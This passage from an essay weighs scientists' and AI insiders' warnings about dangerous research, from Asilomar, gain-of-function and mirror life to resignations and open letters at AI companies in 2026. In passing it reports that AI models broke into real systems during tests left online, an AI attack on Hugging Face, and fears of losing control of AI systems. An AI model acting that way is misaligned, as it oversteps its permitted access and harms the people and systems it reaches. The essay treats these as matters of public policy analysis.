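In 1973 biologists developed a practical way to join DNA from different species and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some of the biologists worried that a bacterium carrying the wrong gene might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous until they understood the risks better.

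The following February, Berg and others held a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The Scientist describes the attendees as "an elite group of scientists, policymakers, and journalists". Most were molecular biologists. They spent several days arguing over which experiments were dangerous and how to contain them. They concluded that nearly all the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these conclusions into official guidelines in 1976.

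Several signatories of the 1974 letter were leaders in the new technique, and pausing risked their lead, since a delay of even a few months can decide who makes a discovery first. Nobody had ordered them to stop, and no one had fallen ill. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own after another scientist objected to it. Laboratories seem to have observed the moratorium widely, although it had no legal force.

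But the scientists were never likely to lose the technique. Participants discussed how the research could continue safely, and few wanted to consider whether it should continue at all. The precautions probably also protected the field. California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering* credits the scientists' rules with heading off a public backlash that could have shut genetic engineering down. A temporary pause that prevents a permanent ban benefits the people who pause, so it is much weaker evidence of impartiality than a recommendation to stop for good.

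Critics have focused on how narrow the question was. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy who wrote a history of the controversy, argued that the organisers turned a dispute about the purposes and control of genetic engineering into a technical problem of laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. The historian Susan Wright made a related argument about the years after Asilomar, when small meetings of scientists helped establish the view that the hazards were slight. She thought politics and biologists' interests had shaped that consensus, along with the evidence.

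Defenders of the Asilomar organisers agree that the organisers narrowed the question. Lewis (2009) writes that the meeting succeeded because they made "a deliberate choice" to deal only with the immediate threat to public health, a question science could in principle answer. This is a fair defence of a four-day meeting, since biologists knew far more about how bacteria survive than about what society should do with human genes. A meeting that took on every issue might not have settled any of them.

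The defence would be stronger if someone else had taken up the remaining questions before the research resumed. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the Asilomar meeting's legacy is its approach to self-regulation rather than its particular rules. He says people now treat it as a "near-mythic" model of how scientists can secure public trust by governing themselves. He has long objected that this model lets scientists decide which of a technology's problems deserve public attention, and when. That choice gives insiders considerable power even if they answer every question honestly.

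Later evidence supports the scientists on the question they did ask. NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s, and Fredrickson, its director at the time, calls 1979 to 1981 a "winding down" in his memoir. Thousands of laboratories have since used recombinant DNA without any known epidemic, and bacteria with a human gene have made insulin for diabetics since the early 1980s. The early fears were therefore largely mistaken. Insiders helped to raise them, which counts against the idea that insiders always play down the dangers of their work.

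The safety record is irrelevant to the subjects that the 1975 Asilomar meeting left out. The Soviet Union secretly used genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of children whose genes he had edited. A wider discussion in 1975 might not have prevented either. About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary and discussed the future of biotechnology in general, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books.

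### Making pathogens more dangerous

Some scientists alter viruses or bacteria so that they spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. Supporters say this gain-of-function research helps predict how diseases will evolve and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape and start a pandemic. Unlike the 1974 debate over recombinant DNA, this dispute has lasted more than a decade and publicly divided scientists.

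It became prominent in late 2011, after two teams made forms of bird flu that could pass between mammals. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause. They said they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and others discuss it. The pause lasted about a year, until the researchers declared that it had served its purpose and resumed the work where their governments allowed it. As at Asilomar, the people who had stopped the work also decided when it was safe to start again.

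Accidents at US government laboratories revived the argument in 2014, and that July two groups of scientists issued rival statements. The Cambridge Working Group, in which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch was prominent, wanted researchers to curtail creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could do such work safely and that it was essential for understanding disease.

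Many in the second group were virologists and microbiologists whose own research might be affected, while the first group included many epidemiologists and others who could support a halt without closing a laboratory. The groups also differed in expertise, since virologists know more about containment and epidemiologists know more about how outbreaks spread. As with the life scientists and engineers who disagreed about nuclear waste, we can't tell from who took which side whether stakes or expertise mattered more.

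In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some of this research on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to study the risks and benefits. Its report was more than a thousand pages long but mostly compared risks with one another, because records of laboratory accidents were too poor to estimate firmly how often a pandemic would result. A federal advisory board drew on the report in 2016 and concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight.

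NIH had paid for the experiments in dispute, and it also chose and paid the assessor, Gryphon. Before the reform, the factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors. There is no evidence that this arrangement changed Gryphon's findings, but an agency without a research programme to defend would have been a better client.

New rules in 2017 ended the funding pause and required a committee at the US health department to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. The committee saw only the proposals that NIH referred to it, which were very few. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it and to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

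The White House criticized insiders in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which says researchers "have not acknowledged the legitimate potential for societal harms". This is false as a general claim, since scientists had paused the work in 2012 and many had campaigned against it in 2014. The fact sheet also says that laboratory accidents or similar incidents probably caused COVID-19, but experts still disagree about this.

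On 18 June, NIH issued a notice requiring institutions to review all their projects by 30 June (Elliott, 2025). The government suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The follow-up to the order, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), bans federal funding for research that could bring about any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if it could also seriously harm society. A single government-wide body reviews work that might fall under the ban, and its members must be named and have no conflicts of interest. Funding agencies therefore no longer control which risky proposals get a separate review, though they still make the final decision on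 funding.

Insiders remain influential even under a ban. Researchers must judge for themselves whether a proposal might fall within the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which they say it does not. The policy defines "potential" by what people with relevant scientific expertise would expect. Even if the government takes the final decision away from virologists, it still needs someone who understands viruses to say what an experiment is likely to produce.

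Scientists' reactions did not depend only on their interests. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, the American microbiologists' society, said the ban would impede the country's ability to deal with infectious disease. Its members include people who could lose funding. But 虎嗅网 reports that Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thought the policy's uncertain wording could make it either too lax or too strict. His criticism is more informative than ASM's because it goes against his known position.

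It is still unclear who was right. Nobody has traced an outbreak conclusively to this kind of experiment, but the record is too short to offer much reassurance about a rare catastrophe, just as 1,500 reactor-years were too few in 1976. The benefits are equally hard to measure, because a vaccine usually draws on many lines of research and few people can say what would have happened without one of them.

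### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these reversed molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and predators might be unable to digest it.

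A few people had noticed the danger long before. *Mirror Image Biology* (Smith, 2025) quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". Some biologists still considered a mirror cell a worthwhile long-term goal. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, worked towards it until she studied the risks in detail.

In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The wider group of experts behind the assessment came from many disciplines and included two Nobel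 laureates, so the synthetic biologists did not rely on their own judgement of how immune systems or ecosystems would respond. The group also considered stopping altogether, which made its question broader than the one at Asilomar.

Those who had worked towards mirror life gave up an ambition and perhaps some grants, which makes their warning more credible than one from people who had never wanted the organism. But they gave up much less than a career. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think a mirror organism is more than ten years away, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who gave the warning knew of nobody still pursuing mirror bacteria. Adamala could continue to build artificial cells from ordinary molecules. The warning also left room for research on individual mirror molecules, where most of the medical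 promise lies.

The warning has also created new stakes. Its supporters set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises meetings on the risks and asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on them in September 2025. Asking a respected outside body to examine the warning was sensible, but the fund would have less to do if the danger turned out to be small.

There has been more agreement about living mirror microbes, which are still a distant prospect, than about research already under way. ECOticias reported that participants at meetings in 2025 agreed that such a microbe would be dangerous but debated how to handle earlier stages of the work. That September, *Nature* published a commentary by Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, on whether such research should stop. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists the commentary beside a news report on how heated the debate over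 restrictions had become.

Outsiders have since acted on the warning. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to make them. In March 2026, according to Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisers found that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts and were getting closer to making mirror organisms. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties early because these take so long.

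The US ban of July 2026 also covers mirror organisms, in a footnote to its list of dangerous outcomes, but it applies only to federal funding. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life, and that some scientists thought a ban was premature.

No later evidence can yet confirm or refute the advice. Experiments on individual mirror molecules can test parts of the argument, such as whether an immune system responds to them. A complete test would require making the organism, which the authors want to prevent.

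### Whether insiders stop only what they can spare

The four cases suggest that insiders are more willing to give up a project that is distant, narrow or replaceable than one that currently employs them.

| Work in question | How near it was | What insiders would lose by stopping | Their advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Perhaps five years away | One weapon project among several | Do not build it |
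| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Already in use | A powerful new technique | Resume with precautions |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Already in use | Grants and specialised laboratories | Divided, with many practitioners for continuing |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | More than ten years away | A long-term goal | Do not make them |

Comparisons within a case are more informative than comparisons between cases, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Two comparisons of this kind fit the pattern. The committee that rejected the hydrogen bomb wanted more work on atomic bombs, and scientists who agree about mirror bacteria disagree about the mirror molecules that some of them make today.

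The voluntary pauses of 1974 and 2012 fit this pattern less easily, because the scientists stopped work they were doing at the time. But both pauses were temporary, and their leaders expected to resume. It would be more accurate to say that insiders will interrupt work they depend on, especially when a pause may protect it, but seldom recommend ending it. Some individuals, such as the three General Electric engineers, have recommended ending it, which is one reason to treat the pattern as a tendency, not a rule.

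Even a reliable pattern would not prove that self-interest caused it. Suppose two technologies each have an expected harm of 20. One is in use and has expected benefits of 100. The other is a distant prospect with expected benefits of only 5, because it may never work and other methods might do the same job. An impartial judge would continue the first and stop the second, just as an insider would. To detect bias, one would need to find insiders defending an established technology that well-informed people without a stake would stop.

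The choice of cases is another weakness. If each group were equally likely to advise stopping or continuing whatever its stake, all four cases would match the prediction one time in sixteen. That would be weak support even for a prediction made in advance, and this one came from looking at the cases. The virologists were also divided, so counting them as a match is generous. All four cases are famous because scientists argued in public. A field whose members quietly dropped a profitable line of work, or never discussed its dangers, would be much harder to find.

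A fairer test would begin with a list of every published call since 1945 to halt a line of research, including forgotten ones. One group of historians would rate how close each project was to use and how many of the insiders' jobs depended on it. Another group, who had not seen those ratings, would record what the insiders advised. The test would also need to include what experts in neighbouring fields, who had similar knowledge but less to lose, thought of each proposal at the time.

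## What AI insiders have said about AI, and how far to rely on it

Historians can compare what American physicists advised in 1949 with what the Soviet Union did next, but nobody can yet check AI insiders' advice against later events. For now, outsiders can only weigh it as testimony, by asking who is speaking, what they stand to lose by saying it, and what they were able to observe.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems, has described his own bias. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to the researchers he trained, he writes that he long played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe. He calls this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could go on with work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk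 was remote and that other people would find a fix in time. He could no longer reason this way after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Bengio's confession deserves some weight because it reflects poorly on him. He admits he was wrong about his life's work for years, and wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier. The confession is also unusual, since people seldom notice this kind of bias in themselves, as Murrie's forensic experts showed.

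But Bengio has to reconstruct from memory what caused his beliefs ten years ago, and he now thinks those beliefs were wrong. His letter also contains a more innocent explanation, that ChatGPT showed AI to be much more advanced than he and many others had assumed. An unbiased researcher could have been calm in 2015 and alarmed in 2023 for that reason alone.

A confession of bias assumes that the earlier view was mistaken, so it cannot be used to show that AI is dangerous. Someone who had stopped seeing AI as dangerous might confess just as sincerely that fear of catastrophe had made his work feel important. Bengio's experience also does not show that people now at AI companies reason as he did, but it gives them a good reason to check whether they do.

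Bengio's present view needs checking too. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he recalls that he learned a lot more about AI safety after taking his public stand, which put him in the position of the students who knew their side of the lawsuit before they read the file. He also has a new stake because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. He reports in his letter that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, but tells his readers that it lacks time and "people like you".

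### Why Hinton left Google

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, resigned from Google in May 2023 after about ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Like Bengio, he said recent progress had surprised him. He had expected AI to take at least another 30 to 50 years to become smarter than people.

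Bengio says that his beliefs were biased, while Hinton says that he felt limited in what he could say. Hinton's account is easier to accept, because people know when they are withholding their views. He also praised Google, which makes a grudge unlikely. However, he was 75 and had reason to retire anyway, so his resignation is weaker evidence of conviction than a mid-career researcher's would be.

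Hinton told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he had not. In 2026, insiders who stayed made a version of that excuse their main argument.

### What they saw, what they expect and what they want done

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than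 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained a resignation two weeks earlier. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower progress, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models' abilities less quickly so that work on the risks could keep up.

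These statements mix reports of what the speakers saw with forecasts and with opinions about what should happen.

| Speaker | Report from inside | Forecast | Opinion on continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon (left Anthropic) | Executives admit to more fear in private than in the press | Pressure to race will make companies cut corners | A temporary ban on improving AI may be necessary |
| Benton (left Anthropic) | Many colleagues are terrified | Humanity may not survive AI smarter than people | Holding progress to today's pace could be a win |
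| Hubinger (Anthropic) | There is no plan yet for aligning superintelligence | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | None given |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | AI has advanced drastically fast since about summer 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases within ten years, with serious risks | Slow down, but keep training models |

Insiders have their greatest advantage over outsiders in the first column, though some saw more than others. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that in four months at Anthropic he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that it would. His charge that neither company acts responsibly is therefore partly a prediction. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted by Osterhout (2026) in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Bremmer understated the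 time, by Coxon's account, but his objection is fair when applied to Anthropic's conduct. It has less force against Coxon's report that senior people sound more frightened in private, since anyone who talks with them informally can hear that.

Several other insiders support that report. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes two of them. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called such fears common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers there shared them. Their statements are good evidence that the fear is real and exists in more than one company, but poor evidence of how common it is. These witnesses may mostly know people like themselves, and only about 3% of AI researchers in the 2024 survey named existential risk as their greatest worry. The insiders' replies were also not independent. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo,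 2026), a blog post about the affair, reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called them a preference cascade. As in Kuran's account of 1989, some of the insiders may have been voicing old doubts, but a cascade can also tempt people to sound more certain than they are.

Marks claimed that more senior employees are more worried, which would matter a good deal if correct. MacKenzie's certainty trough suggests instead that executives would be more confident than the people who build the systems. But Marks was giving an impression, and nobody has published a measurement.

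David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". Robinson was much better placed than Coxon to see how a company handles evidence about risk, but "broken" is too vague for outsiders to check. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

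People who accept the same facts may still disagree about what they mean. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during three tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that the company first blamed its operations more than its models' alignment. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents and that better security might be the more attainable place to start, but he declined to predict the future. His diagnosis suits a company that sells security, just as Hubinger's suits a team that works on alignment, and both could be right about different parts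 of the problem.

### Where the ten per cent comes from

Hubinger's forecast drew more attention than his remark about the missing plan, but his job gives readers less reason to rely on the forecast. Someone at Anthropic sees new models months before the public does and can probably make a better guess about next year's. Predicting whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone is much harder, and nobody has a track record of doing it.

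Other people have given similar figures without Hubinger's access. Hinton, three years after leaving Google, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate, and the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey of researchers was 5%. Hubinger's figure therefore probably does not come from secret knowledge. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that, inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, the figure means that a well-informed person cannot rule out disaster, which is still alarming.

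People who share the fear disagree about what to do. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but Amodei wants models to keep improving, while Coxon thought a temporary ban might be needed. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had failed to say what people should do about the danger. That was a little harsh, given Coxon's remark about a ban, but a warning about a technology does little to settle whether it should continue.

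### A letter that cost little to sign

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The published list had 1,171 names at one point, and Willison, a programmer who follows the industry, later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

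Most of the signatories were not defying their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter after its release. Their employees took little risk by signing and may have pleased their managers.

The request was also modest. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the letter and notes that it asks for preparations, not a change of speed now. He thinks the organisers kept it ambiguous on purpose to attract more signatures. Fortune (2026) also found the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably be fatal, thought the letter far too soft. He said experts disagree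 over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or at least 90%. He argued that if engineers disagreed in a similar way about a bridge, it would be closed at once, and that they would look bad if they began a joint statement by saying how much the bridge could improve commutes.

A signature is therefore weak evidence of whether someone wants AI development to stop. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, signed and wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee who signed wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

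The proportions are hard to interpret as well. Mowshowitz reproduces a count made on the evening of publication, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 10% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | about 3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2% | 199 | 10,200 |

Anthropic's staff may worry more because worried people choose to work there. They may also have signed more readily because their chief executive did, or because the organisers knew more of them. The 90% who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the letter. The letter does show that many senior people were willing to say publicly that the industry might need to slow down, which few of them had said together before.

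### "Less conscientious people take their place"

Benton describes the dilemma of many safety researchers he knows. They can stop, in which case "less conscientious people take their place", or they can go on and risk taking part in enormous harm. Companies make the same argument about their rivals. Coxon says Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Amodei applies the argument to countries, writing that refusing to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

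The argument needs at least four premises:

1. If this company stopped, somebody else would build much the same thing at about the same time.
2. That builder would be less careful, and the difference in care would make a disaster noticeably more likely.
3. Staying in the race does not add more danger than the extra care removes.
4. The careful company will remain careful when care becomes expensive.

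The claim that others would continue the work if one company stopped is plausible for AI at present, because several leading companies are close together and Axios describes Chinese models as closing the gap. It is even more plausible for a single researcher, whose employer can hire a replacement. But rivals do not always carry on. Biologists around the world seem to have respected the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, although Sakharov thought the Soviet Union would have built a hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did.

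Outsiders should be more suspicious of the second premise. Bengio notes that each American company claims to be the only one that would deploy the technology morally. If four companies each think they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. One may be right, but outsiders can't tell which from the claims alone. Benton, who had seen Anthropic from the inside, thought the company had avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face partly by luck.

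An example shows how much depends on the third. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening if the careful company gets there first and a 20% chance if a careless rival does. If the careful company stays in and wins half the time, the overall risk is 15%. If it drops out, the risk is 20%, so it should stay. But its presence as another strong competitor may make everyone hurry. If hurrying raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30%, the overall risk with the careful company in the race is 22.5%, so it should drop out. In this example, staying no longer reduces the overall risk once the extra competition raises both risks by a third. Nobody knows the real figures, and the people who would have to estimate them work for the competing companies.

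The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate what their models had done. She also reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Benton thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, and Coxon told Mills that companies under pressure to race have to "cut corners".

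The argument is also very convenient, because it lets people keep their jobs, colleagues and shares while believing that they are reducing the danger. Someone who wanted to stay for those reasons would probably make the argument whether or not it was true, so the fact that many employees make it is weak evidence that it is true. But its convenience does not make any of the four premises false.

Support for common limits is one useful sign that an insider is sincere. A person who builds AI only because others would should want rules that bind everyone, because that reason no longer holds if everyone has to stop or slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to make such rules possible, and Amodei has asked for legislation. One obstacle, Benton points out, is that companies agreeing among themselves to hold back could be liable under antitrust law. An insider who argued that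 others would build AI anyway, but lobbied against common limits, would be much harder to believe.

### Bengio's answer and the case for staying

Bengio rejects the argument outright. He says the evidence shows that neither the United States nor China, nor any of the companies, is prepared to build AI safely, in which case it hardly matters which of them goes first.

This is a good reply to a company that thinks being careful entitles it to build superintelligence, but it is less convincing as advice to a worried employee. Two companies can both be unsafe and still differ in how unsafe they are, as with the 10% and 20% in the example, and an employee who could make one of them slightly safer would be doing something worthwhile. Bengio also holds that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. By that standard both companies should stop, but it does not cover what an employee should do if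 they refuse.

He concedes that people inside have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. This is the strongest part of the case for staying. Hubinger was able to say that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence because he leads the people who would have to write it. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and a conscientious employee might be the only person able to notice. If everyone who worried about the technology resigned, the remaining staff would be less worried without being better informed.

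Insiders' access helps outsiders only if the insiders can speak or can change what the company does. Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, reports that three dismissed researchers warned that their treatment could have a "chilling" effect on others. Influence inside a company is harder to see, because there is no public trace of whether a researcher persuaded a manager to delay a release or tried for years and achieved nothing.

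Bengio quotes Coxon's description of "almost resignation" among colleagues, who accept the race and try to make their own small part of it as safe as possible. If that describes most of those who stay, they are not using the access that justifies staying. Benton took a middle course by leaving to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He did so because he thinks politicians will not restrain the companies while the public can't see what they are doing.

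### Warnings that might pay

People who warn about AI can have selfish reasons too, and critics have suggested three.

Some critics say that warnings advertise the product. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Quartz had earlier written that Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) read partly as a "positioning statement".

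The suspicion fits some warnings better than others. "Our technology may give humanity almost unimaginable power" could appear in a brochure, but a marketing department would probably not approve "we have no plan to control it". Benton also says that Hubinger had been working on these problems for almost a decade, since before anyone made money from language models, so the share sale cannot have given him the opinion. Anthropic's shares rose on the first day when it listed in November. Investors were evidently not frightened off, so warnings like Hubinger's cost the people who gave them less than might have been guessed in September.

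Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. He may well mean it, but nobody was offering him that exchange, so he gave up nothing by saying so.

A more serious charge is that established companies want rules that would shut out competitors. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws for companies at the frontier. The laws would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. They would also let the government block risky training, and would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported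 in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei had acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation attracted such accusations.

One way to assess the charge is to ask whom each measure would burden. Compulsory testing would be a relatively light burden for an established company and could be a heavy one for a newcomer, so Anthropic's support for it proves little about its motives. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic had long supported export controls on chips, but this also proves little, because the controls chiefly hurt Chinese rivals. The waiting period would hold back whichever company was in front. Anthropic is one of the leaders, so that proposal goes against its interest unless it expects to fall behind. Whether the measures serve Anthropic doesn't determine whether they are good, since a rule can protect both the public and an established company.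 Legislators can judge a testing requirement without knowing why Amodei wants it.

Amodei's changes of position during the year are also informative. In January he criticised people who had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. In June he wrote that transparency laws and export controls were "not enough", and by September he wanted slower progress. He seems to have been responding to events, since the summer had brought faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face. A cynic could answer that each new position was also one that Anthropic could accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei's reasoning rather than his motives, saying that he hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

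The third suspicion is that warnings sustain careers in safety. Hubinger's team would matter less if alignment were easy. Benton wants companies to undergo independent assessments, and he was about to join an organisation that carries them out. Bengio was openly recruiting. In each case the belief may have led to the job, as it does for believers who take up philosophy of religion, and Benton gave up a post in which he could already work on safety. Their advice to particular people still calls for more caution than their description of the danger. For example, a researcher deciding whether to leave Google DeepMind should remember that the letter came from someone who would like to hire them.

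Coxon's announcement also aroused suspicion because it was carefully staged. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his posts appeared. The timing shows that he planned for publicity, as anyone with a message might, but it has no bearing on whether he was telling the truth.

### Insiders who play down the danger

The same questions apply to insiders who dismiss the danger. Yann LeCun, the third well-known pioneer of deep learning, has called the fear that AI will wipe out humanity preposterous. For years he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which stood to gain from lighter regulation. He has since started a company to develop an alternative to large language models, so he would benefit if those models turned out to be a dead end.

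Like Hubinger, he formed his opinion before he had his present stake in it. He argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and will not reach human-level intelligence by themselves. Outsiders can test that argument against what the models do, regardless of who pays him. Progress in 2026 has made low expectations of these systems harder to defend, but it does not settle whether going much further will require a different design, or whether a more capable system would be dangerous.

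Reassurance from executives deserves closer questioning. Nolan reports that leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability need not conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. A company preparing to sell shares would like this to be true. Counting failures in successive models can test part of the claim. But fewer failures offer little reassurance if each does more harm, and Nolan adds that failures in stronger models can have more severe consequences.

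Employees at AI companies who find the fear overblown may now be the ones who keep quiet. They have some reason to when their chief executive and several co-founders have signed a letter about the dangers of speed. Very few people at Anthropic publicly called the fear overblown in September. That could mean that hardly anyone there thinks so, or that it had become awkward to say.

### Two statements from one company

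Two claims that Anthropic's staff made within a week of each other show that insiders' statements can deserve different weight. Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of AI's benefits or simply place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Hubinger was reporting something that his job required him to know. If Anthropic had a plan, its head of alignment science would be very unlikely to deny it in public just before a share sale. Suppose there was a 2% chance that he would say there was no plan if one existed, and a 20% chance that he would say so if none did. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and a listener who initially put the probability of there being no plan at 0.5 should raise it to about 0.91. He also had a possible motive to deny a plan, since the lack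 of one is an argument for giving his team more money. If that motive raises the 2% to 5%, the ratio falls to 4 and the listener should raise the probability only to 0.80. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that even a fairly suspicious reader should give his statement weight. This reasoning supports only his claim that there was no plan, not his estimate of 10% in the same post.

Amodei was predicting what foreign governments and rival companies would do if his own company held back. Running Anthropic gives him some knowledge of his competitors but no special insight into what the Chinese government will decide. The claim also justifies his company's existence. A chief executive in his position might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. Hearing him make the claim would then raise a listener's confidence in it from 50% to about 56%. He may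 still be right. Checking would require asking people who study Chinese policy and chip supply, preferably people with no shares in an AI company and no job that depends on stopping one.

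## Rules that let insiders inform a decision without making it

A member of the public can only discount what an insider says, but an institution can also control who sits on a panel, who votes and who pays. Medicine has the longest experience with such rules because panels that write treatment guidelines need specialists, who usually have a stake in the treatments they provide.

### Speaking without voting

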